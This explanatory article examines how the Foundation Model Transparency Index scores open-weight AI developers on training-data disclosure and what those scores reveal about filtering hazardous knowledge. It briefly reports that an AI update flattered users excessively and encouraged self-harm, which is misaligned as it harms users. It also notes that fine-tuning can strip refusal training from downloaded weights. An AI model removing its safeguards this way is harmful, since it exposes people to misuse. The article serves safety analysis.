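# How transparency ratings score open-weight AI developers on training data, and what the scores say about hazard filtering

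## Training data, filtering and the difference between openness and assurance

Transparency ratings for AI measure how much developers tell the public about how they build their models, and much of what the ratings cover concerns training data. The best-known rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), comes from a team led by Stanford researchers and scores developers on 100 disclosure questions worth one point each. People who worry about AI misuse would also like to use such a score as a sign that the developer kept dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, out of the model. Whether they can depends on what developers do to their data and what outsiders can find out about it.

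### How developers gather text and cut it down

A language model learns by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model.

Most training text comes from the web. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers add to it: public datasets, text that users type into the developer's products, material licensed from publishers and platforms, text that paid workers write, and synthetic text from other models.

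Most of the raw web is unusable as training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle, filtered it. AI2 started with 252.6 billion documents that Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages, had collected up to the end of 2024. It removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then pages that were the wrong length, full of symbols or repeated phrases, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Exact copies made up 67% of these. After AI2 removed them, along with near-copies and repeated boilerplate, 9.7 billion documents remained, about 4% of the original number.

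The team then used classifiers, small models that sort documents, to give each page a topic and a quality score, and decided how much of each topic to use. Small trial models did best on a mix weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the scheme gives better pages more weight. One example drops the worst 40% of pages and includes the best 5% seven times.

*CuraWeb* (2026), a newer English web dataset, went through much the same process in a different order. Removing exact duplicates first cut it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult domains then removed only another 5.5%.

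Almost all of this filtering is meant to remove text that would waste computing time or make the model write badly, rather than text that is dangerous. A developer that truthfully reports filtering its data extensively may have done so only for these reasons.

### Five kinds of filter

A developer who claims to have removed "harmful content" could mean several different things. A useful test case for these meanings is a review article from a virology journal, written in ordinary scientific prose, about the mutations that appeared when a strain of bird flu began to spread through the air between laboratory mammals.

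| Filter | What it removes | A document it should catch | Result for the virology article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Spam, gibberish, duplicates | A page that repeats "cheap flights" two hundred times | Passes, probably with a high score |
| Personal data | Details that expose a private individual | A scanned bank statement | Passes; authors' names belong in a published paper |
| Illegal material | Content that is a crime to hold or share | A sexual image of a child | Passes; the article is lawful |
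| Toxicity | Hateful, abusive, profane, violent or sexual material | An old newspaper column full of racial slurs | Passes; the tone is calm |
| Hazard | Knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm | The virology article | Caught |

Whether personal data is sensitive can depend on context. When Ettinger and colleagues cleaned AI2's collection of academic PDFs, they found that a name next to an employer is harmless in a conference paper but sensitive in a bank statement. They decided to filter by whether people produce that type of document for the public to read, which removed 4.9% of the PDFs. *Common Corpus* (2025), a dataset that draws on public-domain books and newspapers, keeps documents that contain personal details but replaces those details with realistic fictitious ones.

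The same dataset uses a toxicity filter because its public-domain books and periodicals are at least 80 years old, and many old texts contain language that developers don't want a model to imitate. Its makers trained a classifier on two million labelled samples to detect this language. Such a classifier learns from examples of abuse, so insults, threats and obscenity raise its score, but a paper on viral mutations contains none of these. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), another open dataset, has a standard cleaning process for plain text with separate steps for language, length, toxicity and personal data, but none for hazardous knowledge.

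A hazard filter has to select documents by subject matter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for biology. The team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on topics close to bioweapons research, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A second model, trained on labelled examples to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, scored the rest. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the final model.

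The filter's stricter form, which skips the second stage, removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Filtering also conflicts with the rest of the process, because AI2's trials favoured including more scientific text and a hazard filter removes some of it. A commercial developer therefore has an obvious reason to skip the filter or apply a light version.

Filtering for toxicity may differ from filtering for hazards in a deeper way. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxic behaviour is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model does not learn it if those documents are left out of its training data. They offer this hypothesis to explain why models trained on less toxic text do not reliably resist attempts to make them misbehave. If it is right, a developer that filters for toxicity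 has made no progress towards filtering for hazards.

### Why the data matters more when anyone can download the model

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer releases nothing else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. A fully open model, such as AI2's Olmo 3, also comes with its training data and training code. The report places BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research collaboration, at the second-highest level of openness because its data and code are available but its licence restricts what users may do with it.

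Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None of them included the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

The developer of a closed model can add protection long after training by screening what users type and what the model answers, banning customers, and withdrawing bad versions. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after it turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It could not withdraw its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same way. People download that model more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A hosting site can take down the model's page, but the copies remain on other people's machines. Nobody monitors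 what those copies do, and anyone who runs one can switch off any screening software that came with it.

The remaining protections are inside the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can remove the refusals by training the model a little further (fine-tuning). O'Brien and colleagues reviewed methods designed to withstand this and found that attackers could undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. The methods were easy to undo because they left the dangerous knowledge in the model.

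If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to supply it, which may be the most expensive part of the attack. The benchmark and document collection that O'Brien and colleagues used as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. However, someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run ten thousand, and a model that lacks a fact can still use it if a user pastes in the relevant paper. Still, experiments in biology have gone well enough that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks data curation among the best available ways to make open models resist tampering. It lists which capabilities curation works for and how to do it at scale as unsolved problems.

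The matter is pressing because open models now trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Mozilla, and because developers have to filter data before training. A developer that skipped filtering or did it badly may have to train the model again from the start. The weights come with no record of whether or how the developer filtered its data, so people who download them turn to the developer's documents and to ratings of those documents.

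### Transparency, openness and assurance

The FMTI team's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. For filtering, assurance is evidence that lets an outsider conclude, without relying on the developer's own description, that the developer applied a filter and that it worked.

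A model can be open without giving outsiders any assurance about its training data. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, puts a model's weights online with a one-page note about the licence. The model is open, but nobody outside the company knows what data it was trained on.

Suppose instead that Larkfield keeps the weights on its own servers and publishes a ninety-page report that lists its data sources and describes a hazard filter down to the keywords. The report is transparent, but readers have only Larkfield's word that the filter ran on the whole dataset, and no evidence that it caught what it should have.

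Suppose a developer, Larkfield, publishes neither its model's weights nor a report, but gives an independent auditor confidential access to its data and filtering code. The auditor reruns the filter on a large sample, tests the finished model on virology questions, and announces that the filter ran and that the model does little better than guessing. The public still knows almost nothing about the rest of the training data, but it has independent assurance about the hazard filtering.

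Another version of the example shows that transparency is not necessarily a sign of safety. Larkfield releases the weights, data and code, and states that it applied no hazard filter. It is open and transparent, and outsiders can confirm from the released data that the dangerous material was included in training.

The auditor in the third version is at least partly realistic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out serious deception. The two upper levels are not yet feasible. The paper argues that public disclosure is not enough, because many important details are properly confidential or need an expert to interpret, and because companies should not assess themselves. The scheme was written for closed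 models, and only part of it applies to open ones, where outsiders can already test the weights and sometimes read the data.

Confidentiality is a fair objection to demanding full disclosure about hazard filters, because a list of the documents a filter removed would help a malicious reader find dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining text as a precaution. However, Casper and colleagues complain that developers often leave out how much data they filtered and how much computing they spent on it, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeded in one model and failed in another. A developer could publish both figures without revealing anything dangerous.

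### The developers and the evidence about them

Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models and releases their weights under a restrictive licence. Mistral, a French company, releases the weights of some of its models and sells others only as a service. Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing models and coordinated BigScience, the international research project that trained BLOOM. BigCode, a collaboration between Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, builds models that write computer code. AI2 makes the Olmo models and publishes the data behind them. IBM makes the Granite models, mainly for businesses. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that also sells mainly to businesses, makes the Jamba models. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model matched one of OpenAI's best on several tests in January 2025. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes the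 Qwen models.

Public weights are a poor guide to how much an individual company discloses. Stanford HAI describes IBM and AI21 Labs as very transparent and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as quite opaque, although all five release weights. On average, open developers are still more transparent than closed ones.

Evidence about whether a developer removed hazardous knowledge varies in how much it depends on the developer's word. Technical reports and model cards, which developers publish alongside their models, depend on it entirely. The FMTI scores disclosures of this kind, so it has the same weakness. Safety scorecards grade a company's precautions more broadly, and European law makes summaries of training data a legal duty. Openness ratings cover whether the data, code and weights can be downloaded, which anyone can check by trying. If a developer has published its data, researchers can search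 it for hazardous documents instead of trusting the description. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train the same model with and without a filter, can show what a filter can do, but not whether a particular company used one.

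## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index turns data disclosures into points

The FMTI team rated developers in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each time, it wrote yes-or-no questions called indicators, picked a model for each developer, gathered information, scored it and then let the company reply. The details of these steps changed between editions, and some of the changes affect what a point for data disclosure means.

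### From question to score

For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) compiled the original 100 indicators from research literature and public concerns about AI and earlier digital technologies, and settled the final list with outside researchers. Each indicator has a one-sentence definition and notes on when to award the point. 32 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing, 33 cover the model itself, and 35 cover its distribution and use. The team kept this list in 2024 and rewrote most of it for 2025.

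The team then chooses one flagship model per developer. In 2023 it chose the model it judged most prominent or capable. In 2025 it agreed on the choice with participating companies, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. A score therefore covers only one model, which may not be representative of an open-weight developer's models. Mistral's 2025 score, for example, is for Medium 3, one of its closed models.

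Documentation for a closely related model may not count. Hugging Face's flagship in 2023 was BLOOMZ, a further-trained version of BLOOM. BigScience had partly described who created BLOOM's training data, its licences and the personal information in it. It had not done the same for the data added to make BLOOMZ, and BLOOMZ earned no points on those subjects. AI2 has no 2025 score because the index covers only companies.

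The researchers based the first edition only on information that developers had published themselves by 15 September 2023. In 2024 they asked 19 developers to write reports answering the 100 questions, which could include previously unpublished information, and 14 did so, according to the project page of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies and received seven reports. They compiled reports from public sources for another six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The other ten declined or did not answer. One said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

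For the six reports it compiled, the team also tried an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. Across all 100 indicators, the agent did fairly well, finding extra material for an average of 13 indicators per company and missing material for 8. On data and other training resources, it did worse than the human searchers, finding extra material for an average of 0.5 indicators per company and missing material for 2.8. Wan and colleagues think this is because such facts are often deep inside a few long technical documents. People checked everything the agent found and set every score.

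Two researchers independently score each indicator 0 or 1, with a written justification, then discuss any differences until they agree. Their initial scores matched in 85.2% of cases in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, when they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 cases.

These figures slightly overstate the raters' consistency, because some agreement would occur by chance. The average score in 2023 was 37, and two raters who each awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.67 that year, which is respectable for judgements of this kind. But kappa only shows that two people read the same document in the same way, so raters could agree completely on how to score a developer's false statement about its data.

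Companies then see their scores and can contest them. In 2023 they had two weeks to do so and could only point to information that was already public. Eight of the ten companies contested scores, disputing 8.75 each on average and gaining an average of 1.25 points. In 2025 companies could also correct or add to their disclosures. They did this for 18.9 indicators on average, and the average gain was 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. Scores move in whole points, so the 9.71 average cannot cover all 13 companies, but it does fit seven, presumably the seven that wrote their own reports. The team then finalizes the scores and publishes them with the disclosures and justifications. The 2025 gain is large, and Wan and colleagues accept that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

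### The ten data indicators of 2023 and 2024

The first two editions had ten indicators in the data category. Another eleven covered the people who label and clean data, outsiders' access to it, and steps to protect privacy and copyright.

| Indicator | What earned the point |
|---|---|
| Data size | A figure in suitable units, to one significant figure |
| Data sources | Named sites, databases or suppliers; "sourced from the Internet" was not enough |
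| Data creators | A reasonable attempt to describe the people who made the data |
| Data source selection | How the developer chose its sources, even if incomplete |
| Data curation | How it organised or modified the data, or a statement that it did not |
| Data augmentation | How it added to the data, for instance with synthetic text, or a statement that it did not |
| Harmful data filtration | A description of the filter, or a statement that there was none |
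| Copyrighted data | Copyright status for some meaningful breakdown of the data |
| Data license | Licence status for some meaningful breakdown of the data |
| Personal information in data | Whether parts of the data include it, whatever the developer did about it |

Harmful data filtration is the only one of the ten indicators that relates directly to hazard filtering. A developer that filters out harmful content is scored on the question "is there a description of the associated filter?" The notes give two examples of harmful content: violence, which falls under toxicity filtering, and child sexual abuse material, which falls under the removal of illegal material. The notes do not exclude knowledge about weapons, so a developer that described a hazard filter would also have earned the point. Describing a filter for swear words would have earned the same point, so the score does not show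 which kind of filter a developer had.

According to the notes, a developer also earns the point if it reports that it does not filter harmful data. A developer that described a careful filter well and one that reported having no filter would therefore both score 1. A developer that disclosed nothing would score 0, whether it had an excellent filter or none.

The notes have similar clauses for curation, augmentation, privacy measures and protections for data workers. Bommasani and colleagues say they generally awarded the point whenever a developer stated explicitly that it did not do something, but that such statements were extremely rare. The filtration point, which four of the ten developers earned in 2023, was therefore probably some evidence that a developer filtered for something. It was weak evidence of filtering for hazards, because few filters concern them.

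The scoring was also lenient. Bommasani and colleagues usually rounded half-points up, gave developers the benefit of the doubt, and awarded points to developers that openly declined to share information. The published scores suggest that raters did not apply this last rule so broadly that a company could earn the filtration point by announcing that its filter was secret. GPT-4 scored zero for computing hardware, compute usage, data size and data sources, even though OpenAI stated in its technical report that it would give no details about hardware, training compute or how it built the dataset.

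### The 2025 redesign

Only nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index are unchanged from earlier versions. The team wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones.

One reason for the revision was that some of the old points had become too easy to earn. A company could get one for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", so the new version requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained for. Other points required more disclosure than any company would give, so the team limited many of them to the five largest sources of a given type of data. It also added subjects that had become important since 2023, such as synthetic data, and began to accept an explanation in place of the information when another party holds it or a contract forbids the company to share it.

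The redesigned index has 20 data indicators in three groups. Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, published 13 company reports. One of these, the *Meta Transparency Report*, gives the full question, award rule and sample answer for each indicator.

Twelve indicators cover how the developer acquired its data. The first is a general list of methods, and the rest go through those methods in turn:

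- the main public datasets
- the name of the web crawler, and how site owners can opt out
- the main sources of data from the developer's own users, and how it notifies those users
- the main licensed sources, and what the developer pays for them
- the main suppliers of newly written human data, the instructions they receive, and the pay, location and protection of the workers
- the models that produced synthetic data, and its purpose

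Five indicators cover the finished dataset. Three concern its size, mix of languages and mix of subject areas. The other two require the developer to name an independent third party with direct access to the data, and to describe the data well enough for outsiders to reassemble it. These two come closest to assurance, because someone with the data could search it for dangerous documents. But a developer earns the point for access by naming a third party that has the data, even if that party has never checked it.

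The remaining three cover processing, which here means any substantive change to the content of the data. A developer would apply a hazard filter at this stage.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Sample answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing methods | Disclosing all the methods | A six-step pipeline that includes removing duplicates, keeping English text and removing child sexual abuse imagery |
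| Data processing purpose | Giving the main purpose of each method | Removes low-quality data; removes data that may be personal or copyrighted; removes toxic data |
| Data processing techniques | Explaining how the developer carries out each method | In-house pattern matching; a classifier trained on Wikipedia; comparison with a database of known abuse images |

None of the questions, award rules or sample answers for the 20 data indicators mention weapons, dangerous biology or chemistry, or hazardous knowledge in general. The closest phrase is "Removes toxic data", which refers to a different kind of filter.

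Wan and colleagues credit the samples with making companies' answers more standardised than in earlier years, and note that IBM followed the samples' format almost throughout. The template therefore prompts companies to mention toxicity and abuse imagery, but not hazards.

The 2025 index no longer has a separate indicator for harmful data filtration. Wan and colleagues describe the processing group as a merger of older indicators on data and on privacy and copyright measures, plus a new one on technique, so all filtering now falls under processing. A developer could not easily report a hazard filter anywhere else. The index has five indicators on safety measures built into the model, but the ones on which measures a developer took and how well they worked cover only post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining. A developer can therefore count teaching a model to refuse questions about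 nerve agents there, but not leaving the chemistry out of the pretraining data.

### Two invented developers

Suppose a company called Ashdown runs its training text through a filter that removes weapons-related documents, and keeps the method secret. Its competitor Pellworth removes only spam and duplicates, and states on its website that it doesn't filter for harmful content.

Under the 2023 and 2024 rules, Pellworth earns the point for harmful data filtration and Ashdown does not. Under the 2025 rules, the result depends on what else each publishes.

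| What the developer publishes | Harmful data filtration, 2023 and 2024 (of 1) | Processing indicators, 2025 (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ashdown: nothing about processing | 0 | 0 |
| Ashdown: every step, including the weapons filter and its purpose, but not how that filter works | Probably 1 | 2 |
| Ashdown: every step except the weapons filter, with purposes and techniques | 0 | 3 |
| Pellworth: only the sentence saying that it filters nothing harmful | 1 | 0 |
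| Pellworth: that sentence, and every step with purposes and techniques | 1 | 3 |

The "probably" is there because raters usually rounded up, and stating a filter's purpose is at least half of describing it. The 2025 column applies the written rules, which don't cover developers that don't filter out harmful data, so real raters might decide differently.

Pellworth's single sentence saying that it has no hazard filter no longer earns any points in 2025. Pellworth can still earn all three points by describing an ordinary pipeline, and the award rules don't penalize it for lacking a hazard filter. The old indicator gave Pellworth a reason to disclose that it had no such filter, but in 2025 it can omit that disclosure without changing its score.

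Ashdown does best by hiding its filter completely. This breaks the award rule, which requires developers to disclose all their methods, but raters see only Ashdown's documents and would not know that a step was missing. If Ashdown admits to the filter but withholds the technique, it loses a point. Saying that the technique is secret is unlikely to help. Amazon stated in 2025 that it does not publicly disclose its protocol for numbering model versions, and Wan and colleagues counted it among the companies without a disclosed protocol.

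Ashdown may be withholding details to avoid guiding people to the documents it removed, but the rule does not require enough detail to do that. The sample techniques are a few words long, and "a classifier trained on labelled biology papers" would be about as detailed as most of them. Ashdown could probably earn the third point without publishing any keywords.

### Disclosure and conduct

Bommasani and colleagues deliberately designed the index to award points for disclosing a practice, whatever the practice is. In their example, a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour earns the wages point, while one that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it does not. They expect some readers to mistake the index for a measure of responsibility, and they warn against it.

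They argue that disclosure has to come first, because outsiders can't judge whether developers act responsibly until they know how those developers build their models. Once the information is public, other people can make that judgement with other tools. There is a good case for applying this to filters. Someone who knows that Pellworth removed no harmful content from its model's training data can plan around that, and knows more than someone who downloads a model whose developer has said nothing about filtering. If developers lost the point for admitting that they don't filter, those without filters would have one more reason to be vague.

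The total therefore doesn't measure conduct, and developers may benefit if readers mistake openness for good conduct. Bommasani and colleagues warn of transparency-washing, in which a company uses its openness to deflect scrutiny of what it does. They also concede that a developer could raise its score without becoming more open in any useful way, for instance by adding small details on the easiest indicators. They recommend reading the index alongside other measures of a company's practices, which is essential for hazard filtering because the total doesn't show whether a developer filtered hazardous material from its training data.

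### Equal weights and yes-or-no scoring

Each indicator is worth one point, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators the team wrote about it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who builds an index must decide how to weight its parts, but they do not include weighting in their list of limitations.

The index gives each of its 100 disclosures one point, although some are arguably more important than others. In 2025 all 13 companies earned the points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Together, those two disclosures count twice as much as an explanation of how a developer filters its data. A developer could in principle score 97 without revealing anything about how it processes its data.

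Unequal weights would require a judgement about what matters most, and a novelist worried about copyright would not choose the same weights as a biosecurity researcher. Different weights also might not change the ranking much. Wan and colleagues publish each company's average over 15 larger subject groups, counting each group equally regardless of how many indicators it contains. This average produces much the same order, with small changes such as Amazon moving ahead of Google. Equal weights are therefore a bigger problem for someone with a single concern than for someone comparing companies overall. Readers concerned about filtering have a further problem because data processing is not one of the 15 groups, and its scores appear only in the individual company reports.

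Bommasani and colleagues chose yes-or-no scoring because a clear threshold between 0 and 1 leaves less room for subjective marking, and because simple questions overlap less. They also note that it loses detail, since a thin disclosure and a thorough one both earn 1 if they meet the threshold, and a partial disclosure that falls short earns 0, the same as no disclosure.

In Meta's 2025 report, Stanford CRFM gave Meta no point for training compute because Meta stated only the hours of processor time used to train Llama 4, and the rule requires the number of arithmetic operations. Meta did earn the point for data size by giving an approximate total for each of two models, although it had not provided the breakdown into text, images and other types of data that the rule requires.

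Developers need to disclose little about their filters to score 1 instead of 0. A developer that writes "removes toxic data, using an in-house classifier" has given a purpose and a technique of the kind the samples suggest. One that published its keyword lists, its error rates and a test of the finished model would earn no more. None of the 20 data indicators covers how much text a filter removed, how much dangerous text it missed, or whether filtering reduced the model's knowledge.

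## How open-weight developers' scores changed from 2023 to 2025

The average FMTI score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Companies did become somewhat more open and then somewhat less so, but much of the rise came from the index team asking companies for information instead of searching for it, and about two thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies the index covered. An individual developer's score can also change because the team scored a different model.

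### The scores

| Developer | Edition | Flagship model | Weights | Total (of 100) | Data score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | 54 | 5 of 10 or lower |
| Meta | 2024 | Llama 2 | Open | 60 | 5 of 10 or lower |
| Meta | 2025 | Llama 4 | Open | 31 | Acquisition 33%, properties 20% |
| Mistral | 2024 | Mistral 7B | Open | 55 | 5 of 10 or lower |
| Mistral | 2025 | Medium 3 | Closed | 18 | Acquisition 0%, properties 0% |
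| Hugging Face, with BigScience | 2023 | BLOOMZ | Open | 53 | 6 of 10 |
| Hugging Face and ServiceNow, with BigCode | 2024 | StarCoder | Open | 85 | 10 of 10 |
| IBM | 2024 | Granite | Closed | 64 | 6 of 10 |
| IBM | 2025 | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | Acquisition 100%, properties 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 2023 | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 25 | 0 of 10 |
| AI21 Labs | 2024 | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 75 | 6 of 10 |
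| AI21 Labs | 2025 | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | Acquisition 92%, properties 0% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | R1 | Open | 32 | Acquisition 17%, properties 20% |
| Alibaba | 2025 | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | Acquisition 17%, properties 20% |

For 2025, the last column shows the share of points earned on the index's 12 data acquisition indicators and its five data properties indicators, which cover the finished dataset.

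Several of the earlier data scores are inferences. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that only StarCoder earned points for data creators, copyright, licences and personal information, so no other developer could score above six out of ten that year. It lists IBM among the three developers with six or more, so IBM scored exactly six. Meta and Mistral are not on the list, so they scored five at most, and Meta's data score was the same in both years. The index is inconsistent about AI21 Labs. It shows a six-point gain from the previous year, which can only mean a rise from zero to six, but omits AI21 Labs from the list of developers with six or more.

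Meta's score is 31 in the main results of the 2025 paper but 28 in one passage. The 13 published scores average 40.69 only if Meta's score is 31.

AI2 has no score because the index covers only companies. Bommasani and colleagues name AI2 and EleutherAI, another research organisation, as prominent developers left out for this reason, and acknowledge that both are often leaders in releasing detailed information about data. Wan and colleagues add that the practices of non-profit and academic developers naturally differ from those of profit-seeking ones. The boundary is a little arbitrary, since BigScience and BigCode are research collaborations whose models have scores because companies took part. The index's figures for open developers therefore omit AI2, which publishes its training data and has ratings from other bodies.

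### What companies disclosed about their data

Training data has been among the weakest subjects in every edition. Developers earned 20% of the points in the data category in 2023 and 34% in 2024. In 2025 they earned 31% for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, the lowest result for any group of indicators. Without IBM, the 2025 figures would be 25% and 8%.

Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition earned no points for data properties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba earned one point each for stating the size of their datasets. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 acquisition points and none for properties, so readers of its report can learn a good deal about where the data came from, but not how much there was or which languages and subjects it covered. IBM was the only company to name the sources it licensed data from.

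Developers would report a hazard filter under data processing. Wan and colleagues publish percentages for 15 subject groups but not for processing, though some companies' processing scores can be worked out from their totals. Meta's points in the 15 groups add up to 31, its entire score, so it earned nothing for processing, whatever filtering it did. Mistral also earned nothing, and IBM earned all three points.

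Access to training data became rarer between the first two editions, even as descriptions of the data improved. The average score on the two indicators for outsiders' access fell from 20% to 7%. With 14 developers, 7% amounts to two points, and both went to StarCoder, which earned all 32 upstream points (those for the data, labour, computing and other resources used to build a model). IBM therefore earned its six data points in 2024 for descriptions that outsiders could not check against the data.

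### The gap between open and closed developers

In 2023 the three developers with open flagship models all finished in the top four. In 2024 the median open developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one. Open developers were furthest ahead on data, data workers and access to the model, while closed developers disclosed more about how they enforced their usage policies. In 2025 the five open developers averaged 50, compared with 34.9 for the eight closed ones.

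Open developers' 15-point lead in average score in 2025 depends on two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 80.5. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average just under 30, which is below the average for closed developers. The median score is also higher for closed developers, at 37 compared with 32 for open developers.

Releasing weights also probably didn't make IBM and AI21 Labs transparent. Both had closed flagships in 2024, when IBM scored 64 and AI21 Labs scored 75. AI21 Labs later scored lower with an open model. Only Meta had an open flagship in all three editions, so the average for "open developers" covers a largely different set of companies each time.

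Their customers may be a better explanation. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, as does Writer, a closed developer that scored 72. Such companies earned about five times as many upstream points as the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, and so wants to know about things like the training data. Amazon is a partial exception, since it is also in this group but scored only 39.

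Some direct evidence supports the explanation. In 2024, some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about their transparency. Others said they were much more open with customers than they could be with the public. A public score may therefore understate what a paying customer can find out, but that extra openness is little help to someone who downloads the weights for free.

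### Why scores rose in 2024

In 2024, companies wrote their own reports for the first time. Each disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, only three points above the 2025 average.

AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75, although the team scored the same model, Jurassic-2, on the same 100 indicators in both years. The company had written a report and published its first model card for Jurassic-2, and roughly half of its points in 2024 came from new information. OpenAI also kept the same flagship, GPT-4, and gained one point. In its only new disclosure, it explained that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Meta, which was scored on Llama 2 both times, gained six points.

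Transparency did improve, because the new information became public. But the 2024 scores partly measure how companies respond when researchers ask them 100 questions and publish the answers under the companies' names, which differs from what they disclose unprompted. A company can also stop taking part the following year.

Some of the new information was also very brief. More of it concerned data workers than any other subject, largely because BigCode, Microsoft and Mistral said they employed none from outside their own organisations. The average score for data labour was 50% across all 14 developers and 36% without those three, so each of the three must have earned all seven points on the subject. Such a statement is informative, but it takes much less work than describing a workforce's wages, locations and protections.

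Another reason Hugging Face's score rose from 53 to 85 is that the two scores are for different kinds of model, BLOOMZ and StarCoder, from different collaborations. StarCoder, which writes computer code, earned four more points for data than BLOOMZ. These appear to be the points for data creators, copyright, licences and personal information, all subjects on which BLOOMZ lacked documentation. BigCode, which made StarCoder, documented its data better than BLOOMZ's developers had, but this is weak evidence that Hugging Face itself became more open.

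In 2024 companies also chose which of their models Bommasani and colleagues would score. The researchers could not check the choice against a company's internal records, and they warn that a developer might pick its most transparent model to raise its score.

### How much of the 2025 fall comes from different companies

The average score of the nine companies rated in both 2024 and 2025 fell about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2, while the average for the whole index fell 17. The rest of the fall comes from changes in which companies were rated. The five developers that left the index, including BigCode, had averaged 62.6 in 2024. The four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

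The headline average fell by 17 points, but the median change among the nine companies was a loss of 6. Seven of them scored lower than before, with losses ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, while Writer gained 16 points and IBM gained 31.

Six companies have scores in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
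| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

As a group, the six developers scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but higher than in 2023. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had the lowest scores in 2023, gained the most over the period.

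Even these comparisons are between answers to different questions, because the team rewrote most of the indicators for 2025. Wan and colleagues do not rescore the 2024 reports under the new rules, so it is unclear how much of the six-point fall comes from harder questions. IBM's 95 shows that a very high score is possible under the new indicators, but they may still have affected other developers' scores.

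### Who wrote the report

Bommasani and colleagues report on the index's project page that the share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The seven companies that wrote their own 2025 reports had an average score of 54, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the index team compiled.

The difference is largest for the upstream indicators, where only company-prepared reports earned a point on 59% (about 20 of the 34). The same was true for 17% of indicators about the model itself and 22% of those about its distribution and use. Some upstream facts, such as how a company organises the staff who build its models, are unlikely to be public unless somebody asks for them.

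Who wrote the report matters when comparing open-weight developers with each other. AI21 Labs earned 11 of 12 points for data acquisition with a report it wrote, while DeepSeek and Alibaba earned 2 each from reports that outsiders compiled. Some of the nine-point difference may reflect information that the two Chinese companies would have supplied if they had filled in the form. Neither company has an earlier score to compare with its 2025 result.

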